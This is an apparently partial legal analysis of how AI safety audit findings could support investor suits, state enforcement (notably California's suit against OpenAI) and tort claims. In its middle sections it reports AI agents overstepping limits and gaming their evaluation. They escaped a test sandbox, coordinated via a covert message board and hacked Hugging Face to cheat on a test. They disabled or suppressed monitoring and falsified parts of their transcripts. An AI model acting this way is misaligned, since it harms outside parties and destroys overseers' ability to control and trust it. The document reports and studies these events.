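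Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators but putting off other measures to slow development until the whole industry agrees to them. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic also disclosed its legal dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

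These warnings did not deter buyers. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) had announced an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and Stan's figures imply a final price of about $83. Investors who accept such broad risks in advance may not react much when an auditor finds a minor example of one. But much securities litigation depends on the difference between a warning that something might happen and news that it already has.

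### What investors have to prove

Most securities fraud claims rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which was made under it. Investors must have bought or sold shares in connection with the fraud, and must prove each element in the table.

| Element | What it means | How an audit report could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or misleading statement | The company said something untrue, or left out a fact that made its words misleading | It compares the company's claims with internal records |
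| Materiality | A reasonable investor would have considered the fact important | It describes how serious the departure was |
| Scienter | The speaker knew that the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it | It may show when managers learned of the problem |
| Reliance | The investor relied on the statement | Not much, but courts usually presume reliance if the shares trade in an efficient market |
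| Loss and loss causation | The investor lost money because the truth came out | Its publication may be the moment when the truth came out |

A "material deviation" under Illinois law doesn't automatically satisfy the materiality test. The auditor asks whether the company departed significantly from its framework, while a court asks whether the departure would have mattered to someone buying shares. An auditor might reasonably call a skipped assessment material even if investors would have ignored it.

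Scienter is often the hardest element to establish. Since 1995, investors' complaints have had to include facts that support a strong inference of scienter, and courts normally delay discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss. Investors therefore need good evidence before they can demand the company's files. A public audit report could supply that evidence, particularly if the auditor records that senior managers approved the departure.

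Buyers in Anthropic's listing have an easier way to sue. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material errors in the registration statement for its shares, even if nobody meant to deceive. Investors must sue within three years of the offering and within one year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the error. A first Illinois audit report in 2028 could arrive in time if it revealed that something in the November 2026 documents was false, but findings about later conduct alone wouldn't be enough.

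Investors who sue under Section 11 must trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. Tracing becomes difficult once insiders start selling unregistered shares into the same market. Investors in a private company such as OpenAI can still sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, but because its shares don't trade in an efficient market, they generally have to prove that they relied on the misleading statement themselves.

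### An audit report as a corrective disclosure

A corrective disclosure is news that reveals that an earlier statement was false. Investors need one to sue over the false statement because buying shares at an inflated price does not, by itself, count as a loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court required them to show that the misrepresentation caused their loss, which they usually do by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth emerged.

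Suppose the developer that skipped the assessment in the Illinois example is a listed company. On 1 February 2028, its chief executive tells investors that the company assesses every new model before staff use it extensively. The audit report, published on 31 March, contradicts this. The shares, which had been trading at $100, fall by an abnormal 2%, or $2. If investors bought 200 million shares between those dates and still held them, the company could face a claim for up to $400 million, 400 times the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation.

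Redacting the finding could make such a claim larger. If the company hid the skipped assessment and a journalist revealed it a year later, investors would have had another year to buy at the inflated price.

Courts accept some kinds of bad news more readily than others as a basis for investor suits, and this favours audit reports over watchdog allegations. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered a fraud suit against BofI, an online bank. The bank's shares had fallen about 30% the day after a former internal auditor accused it of serious wrongdoing in a whistleblower suit. The court held that the auditor's allegations could serve as a corrective disclosure, but it rejected anonymous blog posts that drew on public information, partly because their writers had a financial interest in driving the price down.

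A court would probably accept a signed audit report as revealing the truth more readily than an anonymous blog post. An evaluator's announcement that it has begun an investigation would carry less weight, because it doesn't yet show that any statement was false.

An audit report can also help investors sue if the share price fell before the report came out. They might point to an earlier public accident as the corrective disclosure and use the audit to prove that the company's safety claims had been false.

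### Vague promises and generic warnings

Companies often defend these suits by arguing that their statements were what lawyers call puffery, language too vague for anyone to rely on. For example, an auditor who finds a skipped test has not proved "We are deeply committed to safety" false, because it states an aspiration.

The health insurer Cigna won on this defence in circumstances quite similar to an AI audit. Government auditors had examined its Medicare business, and in January 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of widespread failures to follow the rules. Investors sued, pointing to Cigna's earlier statements about its commitment to compliance. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2019 because the statements were too generic. Even a serious official finding was not enough to sustain the suit, because Cigna had made no specific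 promise that the finding contradicted.

Goldman Sachs benefited from a related argument in 2023, when an appeals court ended a class action over the bank's general statements about managing conflicts of interest. The court reasoned that these statements did not closely match the specific misconduct that later came to light.

AI developers' frameworks are often more specific than either company's statements. If a developer writes that it will test each model for help with biological weapons before release, a court can compare that promise with what happened. The developer might argue that it was describing a future plan. US law gives listed companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, although it excludes statements made in an initial public offering. The developer can't make that argument about a transparency report in which it says it has already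 run the test.

Long lists of risks only partly protect companies from investor lawsuits. In May 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a suit accusing the clothing retailer Gap of warning that it might misjudge demand when it already had. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), the court accepted that such a warning can mislead investors into thinking the problem has not yet happened. It decided that Gap's warning was not misleading, because every clothing retailer runs that risk, and it distinguished such risks from more discrete or event-driven ones.

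A known failure in a developer's monitoring system looks more like a discrete event. Alphabet was sued for not disclosing such an event. In 2018 it discovered that a fault in Google+ had exposed users' private data, and an internal memo included a warning that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the suit in 2021, and the company settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer would take a similar risk if it warned investors that its safeguards "could" fail after an evaluator had privately shown that they did.

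### How often investors sue, and how the suits end

Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as the 16 in all of 2025. NERA, an economics consultancy, counted 18 in the first half of 2026 and 17 in all of 2025, according to Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026). The two firms classify cases differently, but by both counts the pace of filings has roughly doubled.

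Few of these suits concern catastrophic risk. Of Cornerstone Research's 15 cases, seven involved AI development, and most of the rest concerned data centres, hardware or companies that only use AI. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) sorts the allegations into exaggerated claims about AI, failure to disclose its risks or limits, and algorithms that didn't work. An allegation based on a safety finding would fit the second group best.

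The AI cases made up 13% of the main filings in the first half of 2026 but 73% of the associated fall in market value, or $385 billion. The $385 billion figure comes from raw price movements around the end of each period covered by the suits. Cornerstone Research stresses that the figure doesn't measure liability or likely damages, since it includes losses unrelated to the alleged fraud.

Courts dismiss most securities suits. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counted 105 federal securities class actions of all kinds that ended in the first half of 2026. Courts dismissed 65, and the other 40 settled for a median of $18 million.

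Investor suits over AI capability and safety have had mixed results. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors pursue claims against Upstart, an online lending company, over specific statements about how well its AI model coped with economic change, but dismissed their claims over vaguer praise. In September 2024 a California judge dismissed a complaint by Tesla investors that accused the company of exaggerating the safety of its self-driving technology, partly because some of the statements described future plans, but she allowed the investors to amend it.

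Investors are suing Alphabet, a frontier developer, accusing it of promising to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 while disappointing training results made that unlikely (Levine, 2026, *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*). No court has certified a class. The suit concerns capability rather than safety, but a developer that promised a launch date while an evaluator was privately reporting serious faults could face a similar claim.

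Investors who have a good case on safety may still struggle to calculate damages. Boeing's shareholders accused the company of overstating its commitment to safety after two fatal 737 MAX crashes. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed the order that let them sue as a class, because the shareholders had not explained how they would measure the inflation in Boeing's share price on any given day. Investors in an AI developer would face the same task with fewer years of price data.

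Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf for neglecting their duties. They don't have to prove a false statement or a fall in the share price. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings about copyright and biometric data. Such suits are hard to win because shareholders generally have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. But in 2021 Boeing's directors settled one about their oversight of aircraft safety for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

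An audit report could matter more in a derivative suit than in a fraud claim, because it gives directors a dated, written warning that they can't easily say they missed. Derivative suits are also useful to investors who have little other influence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so unhappy shareholders can't expect to vote the board out.

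## Does a published finding bring regulators?

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had already published a long account of the attack, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published another. This is the closest any case comes to a regulator acting on outside evaluators' findings about a frontier developer. But Bonta could also act on the attack itself, OpenAI's disclosures and a dispute over documents, so the evaluators' findings may have contributed only a little. The evidence in this section comes from incident disclosures, one voluntary assessment, court complaints, watchdog allegations and older enforcement cases from other industries.

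### The attack and the two reports

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to released products and meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, mostly to find a way to cheat on the test.

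OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were. Staff repaired the faults they had found and resumed the tests. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the company publicly admitted its role in the incident two days later.

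OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the evaluators checked. Before the analysis came out, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

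None of this is a finding of non-compliance. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, so it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Nobody asked the evaluators to assess whether OpenAI had kept the promises in its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. A regulator alleging a broken promise would have to compare the evaluators' report with the framework.

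The evaluators may also have written more gently than a regulator would. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside evaluators affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim. The first uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading advertising. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while knowing that the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed.

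He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of these policies is the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous monitoring. The same conclusion from an auditor would be a non-compliance finding, but this is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and no court has tested it.

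The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bonta argues that almost any computer connected to the internet could be the next target, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This claim doesn't depend on a false promise, so a state could bring it against a developer that had made no promises.

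Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay for removing paint from old houses, partly because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. Bonta has the advantage of suing in California, but his claim goes further than the lead paint case because he is asking a court to treat the risk of future attacks as a nuisance, while the paint was already in the houses.

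Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the danger and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. He also wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Some news reports say he is seeking damages, but the title of the complaint lists penalties and other relief.

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the maximum for both defendants would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 Californian customers who had received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $500 million. The higher figure is realistic for a deception case. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million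 against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications.

An attorney general might prefer a general consumer protection law to SB 53, because under SB 53 one broken commitment may count as a single violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million.

### Whose words did Bonta use?

Bonta's lawyers based much of the complaint on OpenAI's own statements. The table lists the main material, including two OpenAI publications described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

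| Material | Where it came from | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, including the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's public statements | OpenAI made promises that it did not keep |
| Internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's disclosure in early October | The safeguards were still failing after July |
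| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research report, about a month later | The danger will grow |
| A "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term | Current and former OpenAI employees | People inside the company recognised the danger |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 attacked | The same figures as METR and Redwood's | The attack was large and coordinated |
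| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI's answer to the attorney general | July was not an isolated failure |

The evaluators' figures establish the scale of the attack, but they don't show that OpenAI misled anyone. To show that, Bonta needs the company's assurances and evidence of what its staff knew. OpenAI has admitted that one team saw warning signs in May, and this admission may therefore be more damaging than anything in the METR report.

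OpenAI is likely to dispute one allegation in the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, and in its August account it wrote that it had notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring did work, but only about eleven days after the agents had regained access to the internet. That would weaken the allegation that the monitoring was a sham, though it would hardly prove that the oversight was constant.

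OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

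The reports are good evidence of how OpenAI behaved after the attack, but weaker evidence against the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told people beforehand.

### What triggered the suit?

The order of events rules out the simplest account, in which evaluators published a finding and regulators then took notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
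| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish their reports |
| Early September | Bonta's formal investigation becomes public |
| 25 September | OpenAI says its models may also have targeted government websites, and announces a pause in training its most capable models |
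| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents |
| 1 October | OpenAI ends the pause |
| 16 November | Bonta sues |

The fifteen attorneys general acted more than three weeks before the evaluators published. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), Iowa's Brenna Bird led the group, which wanted OpenAI to keep everything about the intrusion. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico story, quotes Bonta saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

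OpenAI's disclosure mattered because it identified the company responsible. Hugging Face had detected the attack but had not publicly linked it to OpenAI. Without the disclosure, investigators would have had to trace the agents themselves, though they might eventually have succeeded.

The formal investigation became public within two weeks of the METR report. The report may have helped turn informal contact into an investigation, since it showed the attack was far larger than people had thought. The timing alone can't establish this, because OpenAI published its own detailed account on the same day.

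By November Bonta was also relying on later events. He told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 known incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint also describes attacks on foreign government databases and on OpenAI's own internal systems.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) leads *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* with this accusation. OpenAI says it engaged constructively, which amounts to a denial, and outsiders can't judge the dispute without seeing the correspondence.

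The attack and OpenAI's admission started the inquiry. The later incidents and the argument over documents probably explain why Bonta sued only 47 days after serving the subpoena instead of negotiating a settlement. The evaluators' findings mainly gave Bonta's lawyers reliable facts about an attack they were already investigating.

### Why OpenAI and not Anthropic or Meta?

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' intentions. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Meta, whose internal models METR also studied, has had agent incidents too. No US state appears to have sued Anthropic or Meta over these incidents.

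One likely reason is the scale of the attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's systems. Another is Bonta's unusual relationship with OpenAI, which signed a binding agreement with security commitments when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The commitments include an internal committee to review each model's safety. Having accepted them, Bonta has a strong reason to act when they seem to have failed. He also accuses OpenAI of withholding records, and he has not publicly accused Anthropic or Meta of doing so.

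These differences don't clear the other two companies. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complies with state law. Being singled out is rarely a legal defence, because prosecutors may start with the worst case or the easiest one to prove.

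The European Commission seems to be treating Anthropic and OpenAI alike. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If it does, the Commission might have no power to fine either company for it. The reported plans do not mention Meta.

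### How a safety promise becomes a deception claim

Most US states, like the federal government, ban deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. California's test is similar. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money, which makes the claim much easier to prove than securities fraud.

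Suppose a developer states on its website in January that it monitors all its internal agents continuously. In March a software change leaves a third of them unmonitored, and in June an evaluator publishes this finding, including the date of the change. The statement was true in January, but the developer left it on the website after it became false, so customers who read it in April were misled.

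What a developer knew still affects the penalty. California courts must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. If the evaluator had privately warned the developer in April and the claim stayed up until June, a judge could treat those two months more severely. For the same reason, statements that OpenAI made after late May, when one of its teams saw forbidden internet access, are at the greatest risk of a heavier penalty.

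OpenAI could reasonably argue that its assurances didn't matter to buyers, because people who pay for ChatGPT don't care how it tests unreleased models and its business customers stayed after the attack. Bonta could reply that many customers had no safer alternative, or that a security assurance can matter to buyers even if they stay after the company breaks it.

A developer might also argue that a safety framework contributes to public debate and is not advertising. Nike made a similar argument in California after critics accused it of tolerating sweatshops. The company had defended its suppliers' working conditions in press releases and letters, while a leaked Ernst & Young audit described dangerous chemical exposure and excessive hours at a factory in Vietnam. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that Nike's factual claims about its own operations could count as commercial speech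 and so fall under false advertising laws. Nike later settled without a trial, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

A technical finding can lead to a deception case even if the researchers never allege deception, as happened with Volkswagen. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which one Volkswagen diesel emitted up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, but they did not know why. California and federal regulators ran their own tests and pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted using software that cheated on emissions tests. The FTC sued over its "clean diesel" advertising in March 2016, nearly two years after the finding was published, and regulators with legal powers had to do much of the investigating in between.

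Like the road tests, the METR report documented behaviour but did not address whether the company had broken a promise. An Illinois auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its published framework, which would save regulators that step.

### What other regulators have done

Watchdogs have had less visible success under SB 53 itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

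The Midas Project made another SB 53 allegation against OpenAI in September. California does not appear to have announced a penalty over either allegation, though an official may have followed up in private. The first page of Bonta's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The attack in the Hugging Face case, which had an identifiable victim, led to a subpoena and a lawsuit, while the watchdog, working from public documents, received a refusal to comment.

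At least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Boone writes that they accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults, and say its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits arose from reported harm to users, apparently not from an auditor's finding.

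Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, also combining claims of deception and public nuisance, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while "falsely assuring users it was safe", in the words of the attorney general's summary. An outside evaluator's report could serve as such a warning, even if the evaluator never accused the company of breaking a rule.

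The FTC also opened an inquiry in 2026. An inquiry lets the agency demand information, but it is not an accusation and often ends without a case. Even a successful FTC case may cost a developer little at first. In 2020 the agency accused Zoom, the video-calling company, of falsely claiming that its calls had end-to-end encryption, months after journalists reported that they didn't. Zoom settled without paying a fine. Breaking a settlement is much more expensive. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy. Once a developer has settled a deception case, any later audit finding could therefore expose it to much larger penalties.

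| Action | Main basis | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California v. OpenAI | Incident, company disclosures, evaluators' findings | Filed 16 November; no ruling |
| Fifteen attorneys general and OpenAI | Incident and disclosure | Demand to preserve records; no joint suit announced |
| Suits by at least eight states over ChatGPT | Reported harm to users | Pending |
| Midas Project's SB 53 allegations | Public documents | No confirmed investigation |
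| Federal Trade Commission | Agency inquiry | No case announced |
| European Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI | Incident disclosures | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

### Does candour earn leniency?

If regulators punish companies for what they disclose, companies will disclose less. Some agencies therefore promise lighter treatment to companies that report their own violations. California does not appear to have published such a policy for AI developers. SB 53 protects a company that makes an untrue statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but this protection does not reward companies for reporting their own violations.

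The US Environmental Protection Agency has one of the most detailed policies. If a company meets nine conditions, the agency waives the part of the penalty based on how serious the violation was, but the company may still have to pay back any profit from breaking the rules. Among other things, the company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, before a regulator or another outsider would have found it, and fix it. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

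OpenAI would probably not have met the conditions of a self-reporting policy modelled on the environmental one. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its role. OpenAI's own staff had seen forbidden internet access about eight weeks earlier, and under the environmental policy the reporting period starts once any employee has a reasonable basis to suspect a violation. OpenAI could argue that what its staff saw in May did not yet suggest a violation, and it did act quickly once it understood what had happened, going public two days after the alert.

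There is evidence that regulators reward self-reporting. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. The result applies best to companies that come forward voluntarily and commit to policing themselves, under a published policy that sets out what they will get in return.

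Bonta's own record is mixed. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He praised the company for having senior people meet with his staff. Fourteen months later he accused it of stonewalling. The harms were different, but Bonta evidently cares about how a company treats his investigators as well as what it publishes.

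OpenAI's publications hurt the company. Bonta used the October disclosure against it within weeks, and without that disclosure he might not have known that agents had disabled monitoring. Silence would also have been risky, because OpenAI's assurances about monitoring would have stayed uncorrected for longer while its staff knew about the failure. A developer that discloses a fault can limit this risk by correcting its earlier safety claims at the same time.

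Self-reporting policies may also help developers less once audits become compulsory. The Environmental Protection Agency gives companies no credit for reporting violations they find through monitoring or audits required by law. If state attorneys general adopted the same rule for AI, a developer could earn leniency by reporting a fault that METR found in a voluntary assessment in 2027, but not by publishing the same fault in its Illinois audit a year later.

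## Can people harmed by an AI model use a published finding in court?

A person harmed by an AI model can't sue the developer simply for breaking the Illinois audit law, SB 315, because section 25 rules out such suits (known as a "private right of action"). But under section 30, the Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so the person can still bring an ordinary tort suit for negligence or a defective product and offer the audit report as evidence.

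No court has yet had to decide what such a report proves, because the first Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. This section is therefore based on the Act, established rules of tort and evidence, and the filings and early rulings in suits against AI and social media companies. The rules differ between states, and California's matter most for now because the largest group of injury suits against OpenAI is in San Francisco.

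### What the claimant has to prove

In a negligence suit, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that the law compensates. In a strict product liability suit, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

The judge decides whether the company had a duty of care. A company that creates a risk generally owes that duty to the people it might foreseeably hurt, but it usually has no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. OpenAI relies on the second rule in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist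 has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

An audit report can help a claimant establish that the developer owed them a duty of care if it shows that the developer could foresee the harm. A claimant might also argue that the developer took on a duty by publicly promising to test its models. US courts sometimes impose a duty on a company that takes on a safety task to protect others, but usually only if the company's carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on its promise. Few victims of a cyberattack will have read the developer's promise, so reliance would be hard to show.

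An audit finding is more useful for proving breach. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary AI standards carry legal weight, because US courts ask what was reasonable and not just what the industry usually does. They cite a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the idea into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

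B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test would cost $500,000, including the delay, and would cut the chance of a $200 million loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $2 million, so skipping the test looks careless. If the test would cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the saving is $200,000 and skipping it looks reasonable.

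A finding that a developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run is good evidence of negligence, because the developer had already judged the test worth the cost. The finding isn't conclusive, though, because courts generally let juries consider a company's breach of its own rules without treating those rules as the legal standard. This is partly because companies would otherwise set themselves weaker rules.

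The finding is weaker evidence of a product defect. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI* explains that California considers a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Both criteria concern the product, but a skipped safety test is a fault in the company's procedures. A carmaker can skip a crash test and still build a safe car. A finding that the model's safeguards stop working in long conversations would be much better evidence of a defect.

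A finding about a developer's procedures is usually weakest as evidence of causation. The claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had kept its promise, and an auditor has no reason to investigate that.

The audit does little to prove damage, because that evidence comes from the claimant's own records and doctors. Courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence suits. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. Many victims of AI-run cyberattacks would have the same problem, even with a damning audit report.

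### Showing that the developer knew

A finding is most useful for showing that the developer knew about a danger and when it learned of it. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product. A developer can't plausibly deny knowing about a weakness after its auditor has described it in writing. The developer learns of the weakness when it receives the report or an earlier draft, which may be weeks or months before publication.

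A claimant still has to show that a warning would have made a difference. With a warning, a user might have stopped using a chatbot, or a parent might have taken it away from their child. A company hacked by someone else's AI agent would have gained little from a warning on the developer's website, so this kind of claim is better suited to users than to people or companies that weren't using the model.

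A company's knowledge of a risk also affects punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. In California the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the conduct or approved it. An Illinois report must cover the reasons for each material deviation and the authority of senior safety staff, so it could show why the company took the risk and who accepted it.

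The Ford Pinto litigation shows how much such evidence can matter. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but managers went ahead with the design. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned teenager. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

Unlike Ford, a developer that skips a test may not know what the test would have shown. Its conduct looks much more like Ford's if an auditor tells it about the missing test and it keeps selling the untested model. A report that arrives after the injury can show this kind of disregard only if it describes what managers knew beforehand.

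### Negligence per se

Some claimants rely on negligence per se, which treats the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness, to try to avoid arguing about what was reasonable. In California the breach creates a presumption of negligence that the company can rebut, while in Illinois it counts only as evidence of negligence. Lawyers in four of the early ChatGPT suits have pleaded negligence per se, according to a court motion described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

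A claimant who relied on SB 315 would have to show that the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the claimant, which would be very difficult. SB 315 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, but only if they could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as its definition of catastrophic risk requires. A judge could easily decide that the legislature was trying to prevent catastrophes, not a break-in at one business. A suicide after chatbot conversations is even further from the Act's purpose.

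The Act also leaves each developer to write its own framework. Negligence per se makes most sense when legislators have chosen a specific rule, such as a speed limit, that applies to everyone. If a court applied the doctrine to frameworks, two developers could do the same thing and only the one that had promised more would be presumed careless.

The clause against private suits does not necessarily rule out negligence per se. A claimant can argue that negligence is an existing kind of claim, which section 30 preserves, and that they are using the Act only to prove one element of it. Some courts would accept that argument, but others would see it as a way around the legislature's decision to leave enforcement to the attorney general. A claimant who loses the argument can still offer the finding as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

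### Getting the report in front of a jury

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine a document. An audit report is hearsay if the claimant uses it to prove that the developer skipped a test, but not if they use it only to prove that the developer had received a warning.

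The table applies the main federal rules to an audit by a private firm. State rules are similar in most respects.

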